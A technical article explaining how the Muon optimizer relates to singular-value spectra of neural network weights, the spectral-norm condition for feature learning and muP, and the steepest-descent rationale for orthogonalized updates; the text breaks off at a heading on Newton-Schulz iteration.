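# Muon, spectral-norm scaling and the singular values of trained neural network weights

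## Singular values of weight matrices and why interpretability reads them

A neural network consists mostly of matrices. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers from the layer below (the activations) by a table of adjustable numbers (the weight matrix), then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training changes the weight matrices in many small steps, and the optimizer is the rule that computes each step from the network's errors. Most large networks of the past decade were trained with either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, which gives each step roughly the same strength in every direction of the weight matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which Muon trained models nearly twice as fast as Adam.

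Muon manipulates singular values, which matters for interpretability as well as engineering. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network has learned by examining its insides. Some interpretability tools examine only the weight matrices, without running the network on data, and many of those tools look at singular values.

### A weight matrix as a set of stretches

Write x for the input of a layer and W for its weight matrix, so that the layer computes Wx. Feed W every input of length one, and the outputs trace out an ellipsoid, long in some directions and short in others. The lengths of its half-axes, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the singular values of W. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD):

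W = USVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors vᵢ are orthogonal input directions, the vectors uᵢ are orthogonal output directions, and S holds the singular values σᵢ on its diagonal. Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The sum of the k terms with the largest singular values is the closest matrix to W that has at most k non-zero singular values. This is one reason people who want to understand a matrix start from its largest singular values.

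A matrix's singular value spectrum is the list of its singular values. A spectrum is flat, or isotropic in some papers, when its values are nearly equal. Several measures summarize a spectrum in a single number. Two 4-by-4 matrices can show how these measures differ, one with singular values 3, 1, 1, 1 and the other with 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7.

The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, write both norms in terms of λ, the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each λ is the square of a singular value σ, so comparing a λ from that literature with a σ requires taking the square root of λ first.

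Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is 12/9, or 1.33, for the uneven matrix and 4 for the flat one. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are normalized to sum to one. It gives the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. Wang and colleagues square the singular values before normalizing them, while Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, do not. The uneven matrix has an effective rank of 2.31 with squaring and 3.46 without, so effective ranks from the two papers are not directly comparable. Top-k energy is the share of the sum of squared singular values that comes from the k largest.

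| Measure | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 3 | 1.7 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Stable rank | 1.33 | 4 |
| Effective rank (squared values) | 2.31 | 4 |
| Effective rank (plain values) | 3.46 | 4 |
| Top-1 energy | 75% | 25% |

The Frobenius norm barely separates the two matrices. They are about the same size overall and differ in how they distribute it.

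The measures can differ greatly at realistic matrix sizes. Suppose a matrix has 768 singular values, a common width for a small language model, and one of them is 10 while the others are all 1. Its stable rank is under 9, but its effective rank is about 510 when computed on squared singular values and about 754 on plain ones. A single large value sharply lowers stable rank but has much less effect on effective rank, which reflects the whole list. A report that Muon "preserves rank" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure of rank was used.

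### The steps that build the matrix

Let Gₜ be the gradient at step t, the matrix that gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. SGD moves the weights a little way against it:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηGₜ

where η is the learning rate. SGD with momentum replaces the gradient by a running sum of past gradients, which fade by a factor μ at each step:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηBₜ, with Bₜ = μBₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

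Adam keeps two running averages, Mₜ of the gradients and Qₜ of their squared entries, and divides one by the root of the other, entry by entry:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηMₜ / (√Qₜ + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Standard Adam also corrects both averages for their start at zero. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adds a slight shrinkage of the weights at every step.) The division means that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Wang and colleagues, for their theory, switch both averages off, and Adam then reduces to Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η sign(Gₜ): every entry moves by the same amount, up or down.

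A step that changes every entry by the same amount can still be very uneven across singular directions. If every entry of a 4-by-4 gradient is positive, for example, its sign matrix is all ones and has singular values 4, 0, 0, 0. The whole step then lies in one singular direction, even if the gradient had four singular values well above zero.

Muon decomposes its momentum matrix Bₜ as USVᵀ and steps along UVᵀ, which has the same singular directions but all singular values equal to one.

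Muon flattens the update spectrum, which is the set of singular values of a single step. The weight spectrum is the set of singular values of the matrix that all the steps add up to, and it need not be flat even if every update is. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 both have flat spectra, but their sum has singular values 2 and 0. Whether thousands of flat steps produce flat weights depends on how the steps line up with one another and with what the matrix already contains, so it has to be measured. Interpretability tools work only with the weights.

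### Three things people read off a trained spectrum

One use of singular values is to score a model's overall quality. Martin and colleagues take the histogram of squared singular values of each weight matrix and fit a power law, λ to the power −α, to its upper end. A small exponent α means a heavy tail, with some singular values far above the typical one, and their theory predicts that better models have heavier tails. They tested this on hundreds of public vision and language models without access to the training or test data. Scores based on matrix norms tracked reported accuracy among well-trained models but often failed to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. The power-law scores did this better. For years the metrics lacked a statistical justification. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial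 one by deriving a score from a probabilistic model of training. The score is computed from the final layer's weights alone. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training targets exactly, which large language models usually do not.

Outliers are the next signal, and random matrix theory gives a way to identify them. Weights start out random, and the singular values of a large random matrix follow a known curve, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which has sharp upper and lower edges. Any singular value beyond those edges after training is a candidate for something learned. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained small image classifiers to test this. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, most of the singular values still fitted a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve after training, with a few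 larger values above it. They also tested whether the entries of each singular vector followed a Gaussian distribution, as those of a random vector do. The test rejected this only for vectors belonging to the largest singular values. This suggests that the learned part of the matrix is a low-rank addition to leftover noise.

Thamm and colleagues found that if the rule to be learned is itself random, as when one network learns to copy another whose weights are random, the learned weights match the random prediction. A lack of outliers therefore does not prove that a network has learned nothing. They also tested for the power law behind the quality scores in eight layers from four networks, and statistical tests rejected it in six. They conclude that the fitted exponent is a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a property of the tail.

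Outliers also occur in language models. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied Bert, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For each weight matrix, they compared the input singular directions with the directions in which the layer's inputs varied most. In one Bert matrix, the outlying singular vectors had overlaps above 0.5 with those data directions, in a 768-dimensional space where the best match expected by chance is about 0.1. In a Pythia matrix whose singular values all stayed within the range expected of a random matrix, the overlap was negligible. They also sorted the singular values of the Pythia matrices into ten equal groups, set one group at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth made predictions much worse for every type of matrix.

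The smallest singular values were not always noise. In the feed-forward matrices, where outliers also appeared below the lower edge, removing the bottom tenth hurt performance more than removing groups from the middle. When Staats and colleagues fine-tuned Bert on a question-answering task, removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning barely affected accuracy, while removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Treating the largest singular values as signal and the rest as noise is therefore only a fair first approximation for these models.

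The remaining signal is the meaning of the top singular directions. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, every component adds its output to a shared running vector, the residual stream. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, in the image-and-text model CLIP. It treats each pair of singular vectors as an input direction and an output direction for the head, with the singular value as the strength of the link between them. (In work that writes activations as rows, the left singular vectors are the input directions.) In a language model, an output direction can be translated into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and listing the highest-scoring words. *A Primer on the Inner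 Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Millidge and Black (2022) with the idea of applying this method to singular vectors. *Beyond Components* (2025) gives the example of singular directions in attention heads that favour gendered pronouns. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports readable patterns for most heads in the last layer of its model, but for only one head in a middle layer and none in the first.

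### Where Muon comes in

All of these readings rely on an uneven spectrum. A heavy tail has a few values far above the rest, an outlier lies apart from a bulk, and a top direction is stretched more than the others. In the flat matrix of the example, all four singular values are 1.7, so there is no top direction.

These tools were developed largely on networks trained with SGD and Adam. Thamm and colleagues trained their own networks with SGD and momentum, and the image models and early GPT models that Martin and colleagues scored in 2020 predate Muon by at least four years. The tools may not carry over to Muon, which spreads its steps over all directions. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compares two copies of a network for classifying three-dimensional shapes, one trained with Adam and one with Muon, and reports higher stable rank and effective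 rank in the Muon weights at every layer.

Researchers disagree about what this difference means. Wang and colleagues argue that Muon learns rare facts better than Adam because it flattens the weight spectrum. Another view is that flat updates need not add up to flat weights. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) comes closest to this view. It reports that the flattening holds only under certain conditions, and that AdamW loses stable rank on a small text task but not on a small image task. Goyal and Ramkumar accept that Muon keeps the weight spectrum flat, but they say this is easy to achieve because it follows from limiting the largest singular values of each update. They attribute the better training loss to the small singular values that Muon amplifies.

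## The spectral-norm condition for feature learning and its reliance on low-stable-rank gradients

Before the learning rate scales it, every Muon step has the same spectral norm. Whether a step of that size is too big or too small depends on the network's width, the number of entries in each layer's activations. Developers usually tune the learning rate on a small model, because tuning a large one costs too much, and then need a rule for carrying the setting over to a wider model. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives such a rule in terms of spectral norms. Jeremy Bernstein also helped introduce Muon, and he later wrote a version of it with the rule built in.

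The derivation of the spectral-norm condition relies on ordinary gradients having low stable rank, meaning that they stretch inputs strongly along only a few directions. Muon's updates usually don't have low stable rank, so it is not obvious that the condition should hold for them.

### The condition and its notation

Let y = Wx be the output of a layer. The number of entries in x is the layer's fan-in, and the number of entries in y is its fan-out. Yang and colleagues want two things from every hidden layer:

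‖y‖ = Θ(√fan-out) and ‖Δy‖ = Θ(√fan-out)

Here ‖y‖ is the length of y, Δy is the change in y after one training step, and Θ(·) means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors, as the network gets wider". A vector with n entries of size one has length √n, so the first requirement keeps the typical activation at about size one, which suits the usual nonlinear functions. The second requirement keeps the change in a typical activation after one step from shrinking toward zero or growing without bound as width increases.

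Yang and colleagues define feature learning by these two requirements. They note that other authors use the term to mean learning features that people can interpret. That kind of learning requires activations to move, but activations can also move without becoming easier to interpret.

The condition that delivers both requirements concerns the matrices:

‖W‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in)) and ‖ΔW‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in))

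where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. For a square matrix the right-hand side is 1. For a matrix that turns 1,024 inputs into 4,096 outputs it is 2. Because Θ hides constant factors, the condition describes a family of networks of growing width, and nobody can check it on a single matrix.

Yang and colleagues write the spectral norm with a subscript star, which much of the optimization literature uses for the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. For a 1024-by-1024 orthogonal matrix, the two norms differ by a factor of 1,024. Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, defines the starred norm as the nuclear norm, then uses it for the spectral norm a few pages later when restating the condition. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues rescale the norms so that both matrices have norm Θ(1), but the printed conversion factor, √(fan-out/fan-in), must be inverted for the condition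 to come out as Θ(1).

### Deriving the condition

The upper bound comes first. Since W lengthens no vector by more than its spectral norm, an input x of length √fan-in gives

‖y‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in) · √fan-in) = Θ(√fan-out)

After a training step both the weights and the incoming activations have changed, so the change in the output has three terms:

Δy = ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx

The same calculation bounds each term by Θ(√fan-out). The argument then passes from layer to layer, starting from an input of the right length.

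An upper bound alone would not be enough, because a matrix with a large spectral norm can still barely affect the vectors it receives if they lie along directions with small singular values. Yang and colleagues therefore show that the bounds are tight, first for the initial weights and then for the update.

Suppose the initial weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s. The matrix then stretches a fixed input by a factor of about s√fan-out, while its spectral norm, the maximum stretch, is about s(√fan-out + √fan-in). When fan-out is at least fan-in, any fixed input is therefore stretched by at least about half the maximum. This fails for the last layer of a network, where many activations feed a few outputs.

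For the update, consider SGD on a single training example. Let g be the vector that gives, for each entry of y, how fast the error rises as that entry rises. Since yᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over j, raising the weight Wᵢⱼ raises the error at rate gᵢxⱼ. The whole gradient is then the outer product gxᵀ, and the step is

ΔW = −η gxᵀ

This matrix has rank one. Its only non-zero singular value is η‖g‖‖x‖, and the matching input direction is x itself. If the layer now sees the same example again, the step contributes

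ΔW x = −η g (xᵀx), with length η‖g‖‖x‖² = ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖

So the upper bound holds with equality, meaning the step multiplies the norm of the input that produced it by exactly the step's spectral norm. Δy has the required size unless the other two terms happen to cancel the step's contribution.

Training on an input x changes the activations for a different input x′ in proportion to their overlap, xᵀx′. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the standard result that this overlap grows in proportion to fan-in, since the same weights produced both vectors. In wide networks, training on one example therefore changes the activations for others by a comparable amount.

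### What the derivation assumes

The argument so far covers one step, on one example, in a network without nonlinear functions. Yang and colleagues need four assumptions to go further:

- Updates do not nearly cancel the weights or the activations they are added to. The norms then keep their order of magnitude after a step, and the argument repeats for the next one.
- The nonlinear function between layers preserves the order of magnitude of a vector's length. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, roughly does so.
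- When a batch contains several examples, their contributions do not cancel one another. The update is an average of one rank-one matrix per example, and the matrix that came from a given example has to survive the averaging.
- The batch size stays fixed as the network gets wider.

They checked the first three in small ReLU networks and found no sign of failure as width grew. The theory also strictly requires the number of steps to be small relative to the width.

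The fixed batch size is the hardest assumption to reconcile with practice. An update built from B examples has rank at most B, so if the width goes to infinity while B stays fixed, the update must have low rank relative to the width. Language models are far from that limit. Qiu and colleagues put typical batches at millions of tokens, while widths are in the thousands. Each token contributes a rank-one term, so the gradient can have full rank. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Extending μP* and call it a limitation, because larger models generally need larger batches.

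### How low the stable rank of gradients is

If real gradients have a few dominant directions, this must come from the data and the network. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using three-layer networks with two hidden layers of 300 units. They drew batches of different sizes, computed one gradient step for the middle matrix at random initialization, and measured its stable rank, which could be at most 300. It stayed below 10 even for large batches. The update also remained well aligned with the activations of the examples in the batch, and both measurements looked similar after training.

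They also looked for the source of the gradient's low stable rank. The batch gradient is a product of two matrices, one containing the backward signals g and the other the inputs x, and both had low stable rank. This is a plausible explanation but not a guarantee, because the product can still have a flat spectrum if the strong directions of one matrix line up with the weak directions of the other.

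The evidence for transformers is more mixed. *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) measured the stable rank of BERT's weight gradients and found that it stayed low throughout training, as it did in an image network. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for low stable rank in one of the gradient's two factors, the activations. In a transformer with Gaussian random weights, the activations after the nonlinear function in every feed-forward block have a stable rank of at most 2π, about 6.3, regardless of width or text length. The stable rank of the other activations in deeper blocks has a bound that grows with depth but not with width. These results hold at initialization, before any training.

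*MSign* (2026) proves a related result for attention layers during training. If the hidden states and the backward signals have rank at most r, then so do the gradients of all four attention matrices. This result concerns exact rank, though, and a large batch of varied text can easily have full-rank hidden states.

*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) provides a third measurement. It tracks the difference between Muon's momentum and the gradient over all 60,000 training images, in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The stable rank of this difference settled between 1.15 and 1.25 within about 500 steps, at hidden widths of both 512 and 2,048. This fits the scaling argument, which requires that stable rank not grow with width. But the network is small, and the measured matrix is an error term, not the gradient itself.

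*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) seems at first to be evidence against low-stable-rank gradients. It examines the gradient with respect to the scores that Pythia-1B gives to every word in its vocabulary. Fewer than 1,000 singular components reproduce 70% of this gradient, but reproducing 99.9% takes up to 30,000 when the batch holds 500,000 tokens. The number needed for 99.9% keeps rising with the batch size.

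These results are compatible because a matrix can have a few large singular values, and hence a low stable rank, along with a long tail of small ones. SGD keeps the tail small, while Muon raises it to the same size as the rest, so the gradient's low stable rank does not carry over to Muon's update. The score gradient is also not a weight gradient, so it bears on hidden matrices only indirectly.

### Three matrices of width 1,024

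Three 1024-by-1024 matrices, all with spectral norm 1, show how much stable rank matters to the choice of step size.

A Gaussian matrix of this size whose entries have standard deviation s has a spectral norm of about 2s√1024 = 64s, so a spectral norm of 1 requires s = 1/64. Its Frobenius norm is then 1024/64 = 16, and its stable rank is 16² = 256. A rank-one matrix has a single non-zero singular value, so its Frobenius norm is also 1. An orthogonal matrix has 1,024 singular values equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is √1024 = 32. The last two columns show the effect on an input of length 32, the length of a vector with 1,024 entries of size one.

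| Matrix with spectral norm 1 | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Typical entry | Output length, aligned input | Output length, random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 16 | 256 | 1/64 | 32 | 16 |
| Rank-one | 1 | 1 | 1/1024 | 32 | about 1 |
| Orthogonal | 32 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 | 32 |

At initialization, a weight matrix resembles the Gaussian row. An SGD step on one example resembles the rank-one row, and a full-rank Muon step resembles the orthogonal row.

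Some older optimizers size each step so that its Frobenius norm is a fixed fraction of that of the weights. Suppose the fraction is 1% and the update has rank one, so that its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm. At width 1,024 both norms are 0.16, which is 16% of the spectral norm of the weights. At width 4,096 the Gaussian matrix has a Frobenius norm of 32, so the same rule produces a step of 32%, and at width 65,536 the step reaches 128%. A fraction that works on the small model is therefore too large for the large one. Yang and colleagues trace the mistake to the assumption that weights and updates have similar spectra, and they correct the rule by dividing the weights' Frobenius norm by the square root of the smaller dimension.

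The flaw in the Frobenius rule disappears if the update's singular values are all equal. An orthogonal step with 1% of the weights' Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of 0.005 at every width. So whether a Frobenius rule is wrong depends on the optimizer.

Entrywise update rules have a similar problem. With its averages switched off, Adam moves every weight by η. If the gradient has rank one, its matrix of signs also has rank one, with a spectral norm of 1,024 at width 1,024 and 4,096 at width 4,096. The learning rate has to scale as 1/fan-in to compensate.

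Entry sizes also explain the common claim that the weights of very wide networks hardly move in training. A rank-one step with the same spectral norm as the initial matrix changes a typical entry by only 1/1024, against an initial size of 1/64. Relative to the initial matrix, such a step shrinks as the network gets wider if measured by entry size or Frobenius norm, but stays at 100% in spectral norm.

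### Maximal update parametrization

Dividing each initial matrix and each gradient by its spectral norm and multiplying by √(fan-out/fan-in) satisfies the condition. Calculating spectral norms at every step takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues work out in advance how these norms scale.

For the initial weights, the Gaussian formula gives the standard deviation directly. The SGD learning rate is derived from the change in loss, which is Θ(1) for a well-sized step. To first order, this change is the sum of the entrywise products of the step ΔW and the gradient G. Because ΔW and G are proportional and have low rank, its size is about ‖ΔW‖ · ‖G‖, the product of their spectral norms. With ‖ΔW‖ at √(fan-out/fan-in), ‖G‖ must be Θ(√(fan-in/fan-out)). Since ΔW = −ηG, the learning rate η must be Θ(fan-out/fan-in).

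The result reproduces maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. muP scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with width, so that a learning rate tuned on a small model also works for a much larger one. The spectral version takes a few lines of linear algebra and treats all layers alike, whereas the original derivation tracks the distribution of activations in an infinitely wide network and is hard to follow.

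The table below gives the rules for a network with hidden width n, one input and one output. The Muon row uses the factor that Qiu and colleagues derive. Muon normally updates only the hidden matrices.

| | Input layer | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in and fan-out | 1 and n | n and n | n and 1 |
| Initial entry size | 1 | 1/√n | 1/n |
| SGD learning rate | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Adam learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
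| Muon learning rate | not used | 1 | not used |

Two older schemes break the condition. In the standard parametrization, which covers the usual initializations with one learning rate for all layers, the output layer starts with a spectral norm too large by a factor of √n, and the outputs can blow up once training aligns the activations with that layer. The neural tangent parametrization uses a learning rate so small that the change in the hidden matrices vanishes as the network widens.

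Yang and colleagues compared muP with the neural tangent parameterization on 200 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, at widths n from 16 to 4,096. Under muP, the relative changes in the second layer's activations and weights (the latter measured by spectral norm) over training stayed roughly constant with width. Under the neural tangent parameterization, both shrank as 1/√n. The results agreed closely with the theory, which surprised Yang and colleagues because the runs lasted 10,000 steps, more than the largest width and well beyond what the theory covers.

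"A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning" proves that muP is the only stable scaling rule of its type under which the condition holds throughout training, for a fixed number of steps and a wide enough network. The proof applies to optimizers that compute the update to each entry from that entry's own gradient history, such as SGD and Adam. It does not cover Muon, because every entry of Muon's update depends on the whole momentum matrix.

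### Whether the argument survives Muon

The spectral-norm condition formally applies to Muon in the setting of the original theory. Qiu and colleagues consider a single example, whose gradient is gxᵀ. Orthogonalization keeps its one singular direction and sets the singular value to about one, so the Muon step is also a rank-one matrix aligned with x. The condition then requires a learning rate of √(fan-out/fan-in). A batch of fixed size adds a fixed number of directions, which doesn't change the scaling. Qiu and colleagues also show that the more rigorous infinite-width theory extends to Shampoo, a close relative of Muon, and that a similar construction covers Muon.

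In practice a batch has far more tokens than the matrix has directions, and the momentum matrix normally has full rank. A Muon step is then roughly orthogonal, as in the last row of the 1024 example, and the low-rank half of the proof no longer describes it. A simpler argument takes its place. If fan-out is at least fan-in, the orthogonalized matrix UVᵀ has orthonormal columns and preserves the length of every input:

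‖UVᵀx‖ = ‖x‖

When Muon's orthogonalized update is multiplied by √(fan-out/fan-in), it changes the layer's output by exactly √fan-out in length for every input of length √fan-in. The spectral-norm upper bound on the output change is therefore tight without any need for alignment between the input and the update. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) gives an example in a toy model that learns pairs of vectors, where one Muon step from zero weights almost surely produces an orthogonal d-by-d matrix, with spectral norm 1 and squared Frobenius norm d.

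When fan-out is smaller than fan-in, the update matrix must map part of its input space to zero, so it does not change the layer's output for some inputs. This happens in the second matrix of a typical transformer feed-forward block, which reduces 4n activations to n. There, an input in a random direction has half its length in the subspace that the update acts on, so its output moves half as far as the maximum. That fraction does not depend on width, so the scaling holds for such inputs. In an output layer with a fixed number of outputs, the fraction falls towards zero as the network widens.

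The rule still holds, but a low-rank SGD step barely moves the activations of inputs unrelated to the batch, whereas an orthogonal step moves them as far as it moves those of the examples in the batch. The second requirement on activations concerns only how far they move, not whether the direction helps.

Low stable rank still matters for optimizers that set the size of the update through its entries. At width 1,024, an update with entries of typical size one has a spectral norm of 1,024 if it has rank one, but only 32 if it is flat, meaning its singular values are all equal. The muP rule for Adam divides by 1,024 in both cases, which leaves a spectral norm of 1 for the low-rank update and 1/32 for the flat one. At width 4,096 the flat update's norm is 1/64, so its steps get weaker as the model gets wider.

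Qiu and colleagues observed this drift when they trained transformers of width 128 to 4,096 on web text. The best learning rate kept rising with width for AdaMuon, which applies Adam to Muon's output, and for versions of Shampoo that borrow their step size from Adam. The changes in activations late in training also shrank with width. They attribute this to the stable rank of the updates, which starts out independent of width but comes to increase with it during training. Rescaling each update to the exact spectral norm made the changes in activations much more consistent across widths. Muon, unlike AdaMuon and these Shampoo variants, already fixes the spectral norm of its updates.

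Qiu and colleagues found Muon about 1.4 times as compute-efficient as AdamW for language models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they set its learning rate by the spectral condition and made its weight decay proportional to 1/width. When they instead scaled both as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, the ratio fell below 1.1 for the largest model. Disagreement over how much Muon gains at scale may therefore come partly from differences in scaling rules.

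Gupta and colleagues derive the same rule for Muon from the spectral condition, in an analysis that covers six optimizers. The version of Muon with the factor √(fan-out/fan-in) built in needs no further adjustment for width. Their treatment of LAMB, which ties each layer's step to the Frobenius norm of its weights, is less convincing. They treat this norm as equal to the spectral norm, although the two differ by a factor of 16 in the Gaussian example and by more at larger widths. They conclude that LAMB's learning rate needs no scaling, but with low-rank updates it should shrink as 1/√n. In experiments on small transformers, they nevertheless found a learning rate that transferred across widths. This would happen if the stable rank of the updates grew with width, but a learning-rate sweep cannot confirm that it did.

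### What the condition leaves open

The condition limits the size of each step, but thousands of permitted steps can still add up to a large matrix. Zhao objects that muP controls norms across widths but not over a whole training run. His variant, Muon++, removes the part of each update that involves the top singular direction of the weights, so that the largest singular value does not change. This works as long as the step is smaller than the gap between the largest and second-largest singular values. But each step can shrink that gap, and Zhao concedes that it may vanish in very wide matrices, for which he proposes rescaling the weights.

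The condition also fixes only the largest singular value. At width 1,024, a rank-one update, an orthogonal update and any update in between satisfy it equally if their spectral norm is 1. Likewise, a trained weight matrix meets the condition whether all 1,024 of its singular values equal one or only one does and the rest are tiny, although in the second case the activations keep their size only if the inputs line up with the top singular direction. muP therefore gives no reason to expect or prefer weights with a flat singular-value spectrum.

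The update's singular values below the largest also affect training. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tests versions of Muon that orthogonalize only the strongest directions of the momentum and drop the others, in language models of 77, 160 and 354 million parameters. Keeping the top quarter of the directions made training about 10–20% less token-efficient than full Muon, and training with only the top tenth also fell behind. The spectral-norm condition cannot account for these losses, because the truncated updates all have the same spectral norm as a full Muon step.

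## How Muon orthogonalizes an update

Muon raises the weak directions of the momentum matrix to roughly the strength of the strongest one at every step. Its name is short for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz", and one step for a weight matrix W takes three lines:

Bₜ = μBₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = NS(Bₜ)

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)Wₜ − ηγOₜ

Bₜ is the same momentum that SGD uses, with μ usually set to 0.95. NS is the Newton-Schulz iteration, a fast way to approximate the orthogonalized matrix UVᵀ. The scale factor γ depends only on the shape of the matrix. The weight decay λ shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

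### Momentum before orthogonalization

In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues tried the opposite order, orthogonalizing each gradient and then applying momentum. Even in their best setup, the method performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum. Keller Jordan and colleagues found that applying momentum first works better. One likely reason is that noise from individual batches partly cancels in the running sum before orthogonalization amplifies what is left. Applying momentum last also makes the update a sum of orthogonal matrices, whose singular values need not be equal.

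Jordan and colleagues also use Nesterov momentum by default, which adds the newest gradient to the momentum once more before orthogonalizing. It did slightly better than ordinary momentum in every case they tested.

Jordan and colleagues justify orthogonalization by observing that, in transformers, SGD with momentum and Adam typically produce weight-matrix updates with a very high condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest). They describe these updates as almost low-rank, with a few directions dominating the changes to all neurons. They speculate that orthogonalization enlarges "rare directions" that are small in the update but still important for learning. The observation comes from manual inspection, and they give no figures for it.

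*What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* (2025) reports that the spread of the singular values in an update is almost exactly 1 for Muon, around 2 to 3 for SOAP (a relative of Shampoo) and around 12 for Adam. A matrix whose singular values differ by a factor of 12 is uneven but far from low-rank, so Jordan and colleagues' description of updates as nearly low-rank may not fit every network.

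### The steepest step under a spectral-norm limit

There is also a mathematical argument for UVᵀ. Suppose a step ΔW may take any form as long as its spectral norm is at most η. To first order, the loss changes by ⟨G, ΔW⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of the gradient and the step. Writing the gradient as G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … turns this into

⟨G, ΔW⟩ = σ₁(u₁ᵀΔWv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀΔWv₂) + …

Because uᵢ and vᵢ have length one and ΔW stretches no vector by more than a factor of η, each bracket uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ is at least −η. The step ΔW = −ηUVᵀ brings every bracket to −η at once, so to first order no other permitted step lowers the loss by more. The decrease is η(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), which is η times the nuclear norm of the gradient.

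If a gradient has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the step's spectral norm is limited to η = 0.1, the orthogonalized step lowers the loss by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. An SGD step with the same spectral norm has singular values of 0.1, 0.033, 0.033 and 0.033, and it lowers the loss by only 0.4. A spectral-norm limit applies to each singular direction separately, so a full-sized step in one direction leaves just as much room in the others. A Frobenius-norm limit applies to all the directions together, so a larger step in one leaves less room in the others, and the best step is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD.

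If the limit applies instead to the largest entry of the step, the best step is the sign matrix, which is Adam with its averages switched off. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gives the general result that, whatever norm limits the step, the best achievable decrease is η times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the spectral norm is the nuclear norm.

Bernstein and Newhouse proved the spectral-norm case in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) while analysing Shampoo, which multiplies the gradient by two matrices that it accumulates from past gradients. Without the accumulation, each matrix divides every singular value σ of the gradient by √σ, so the result has singular values σ/(√σ · √σ) = 1 and equals UVᵀ. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Carlson and colleagues, who introduced stochastic spectral descent in 2015 for restricted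 Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network.

The derivation shows which step is best for a given norm, but the choice of the spectral norm needs its own justification. Bernstein and Newhouse offer one for a linear model with squared error. If the inputs have length √fan-in, then for any step

loss after the step ≤ loss before + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½ (fan-in/fan-out) ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm. The step that minimizes the right-hand side points along −UVᵀ, and its size is fan-out/fan-in times the nuclear norm of the gradient. Muon keeps the direction but replaces the nuclear norm with a learning rate chosen in advance, so its steps do not shrink when the gradient does. The bound covers a single linear layer, and extending it to deep networks takes heavier machinery.

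Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, object that the steepest-descent argument leaves out momentum and weight decay. With either one, Muon no longer strictly takes the steepest step. Lecture slides from ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research network, handle momentum by treating Bₜ as an estimate of the gradient over the full data set. How close the step is to the steepest one then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

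### Newton-Schulz iteration

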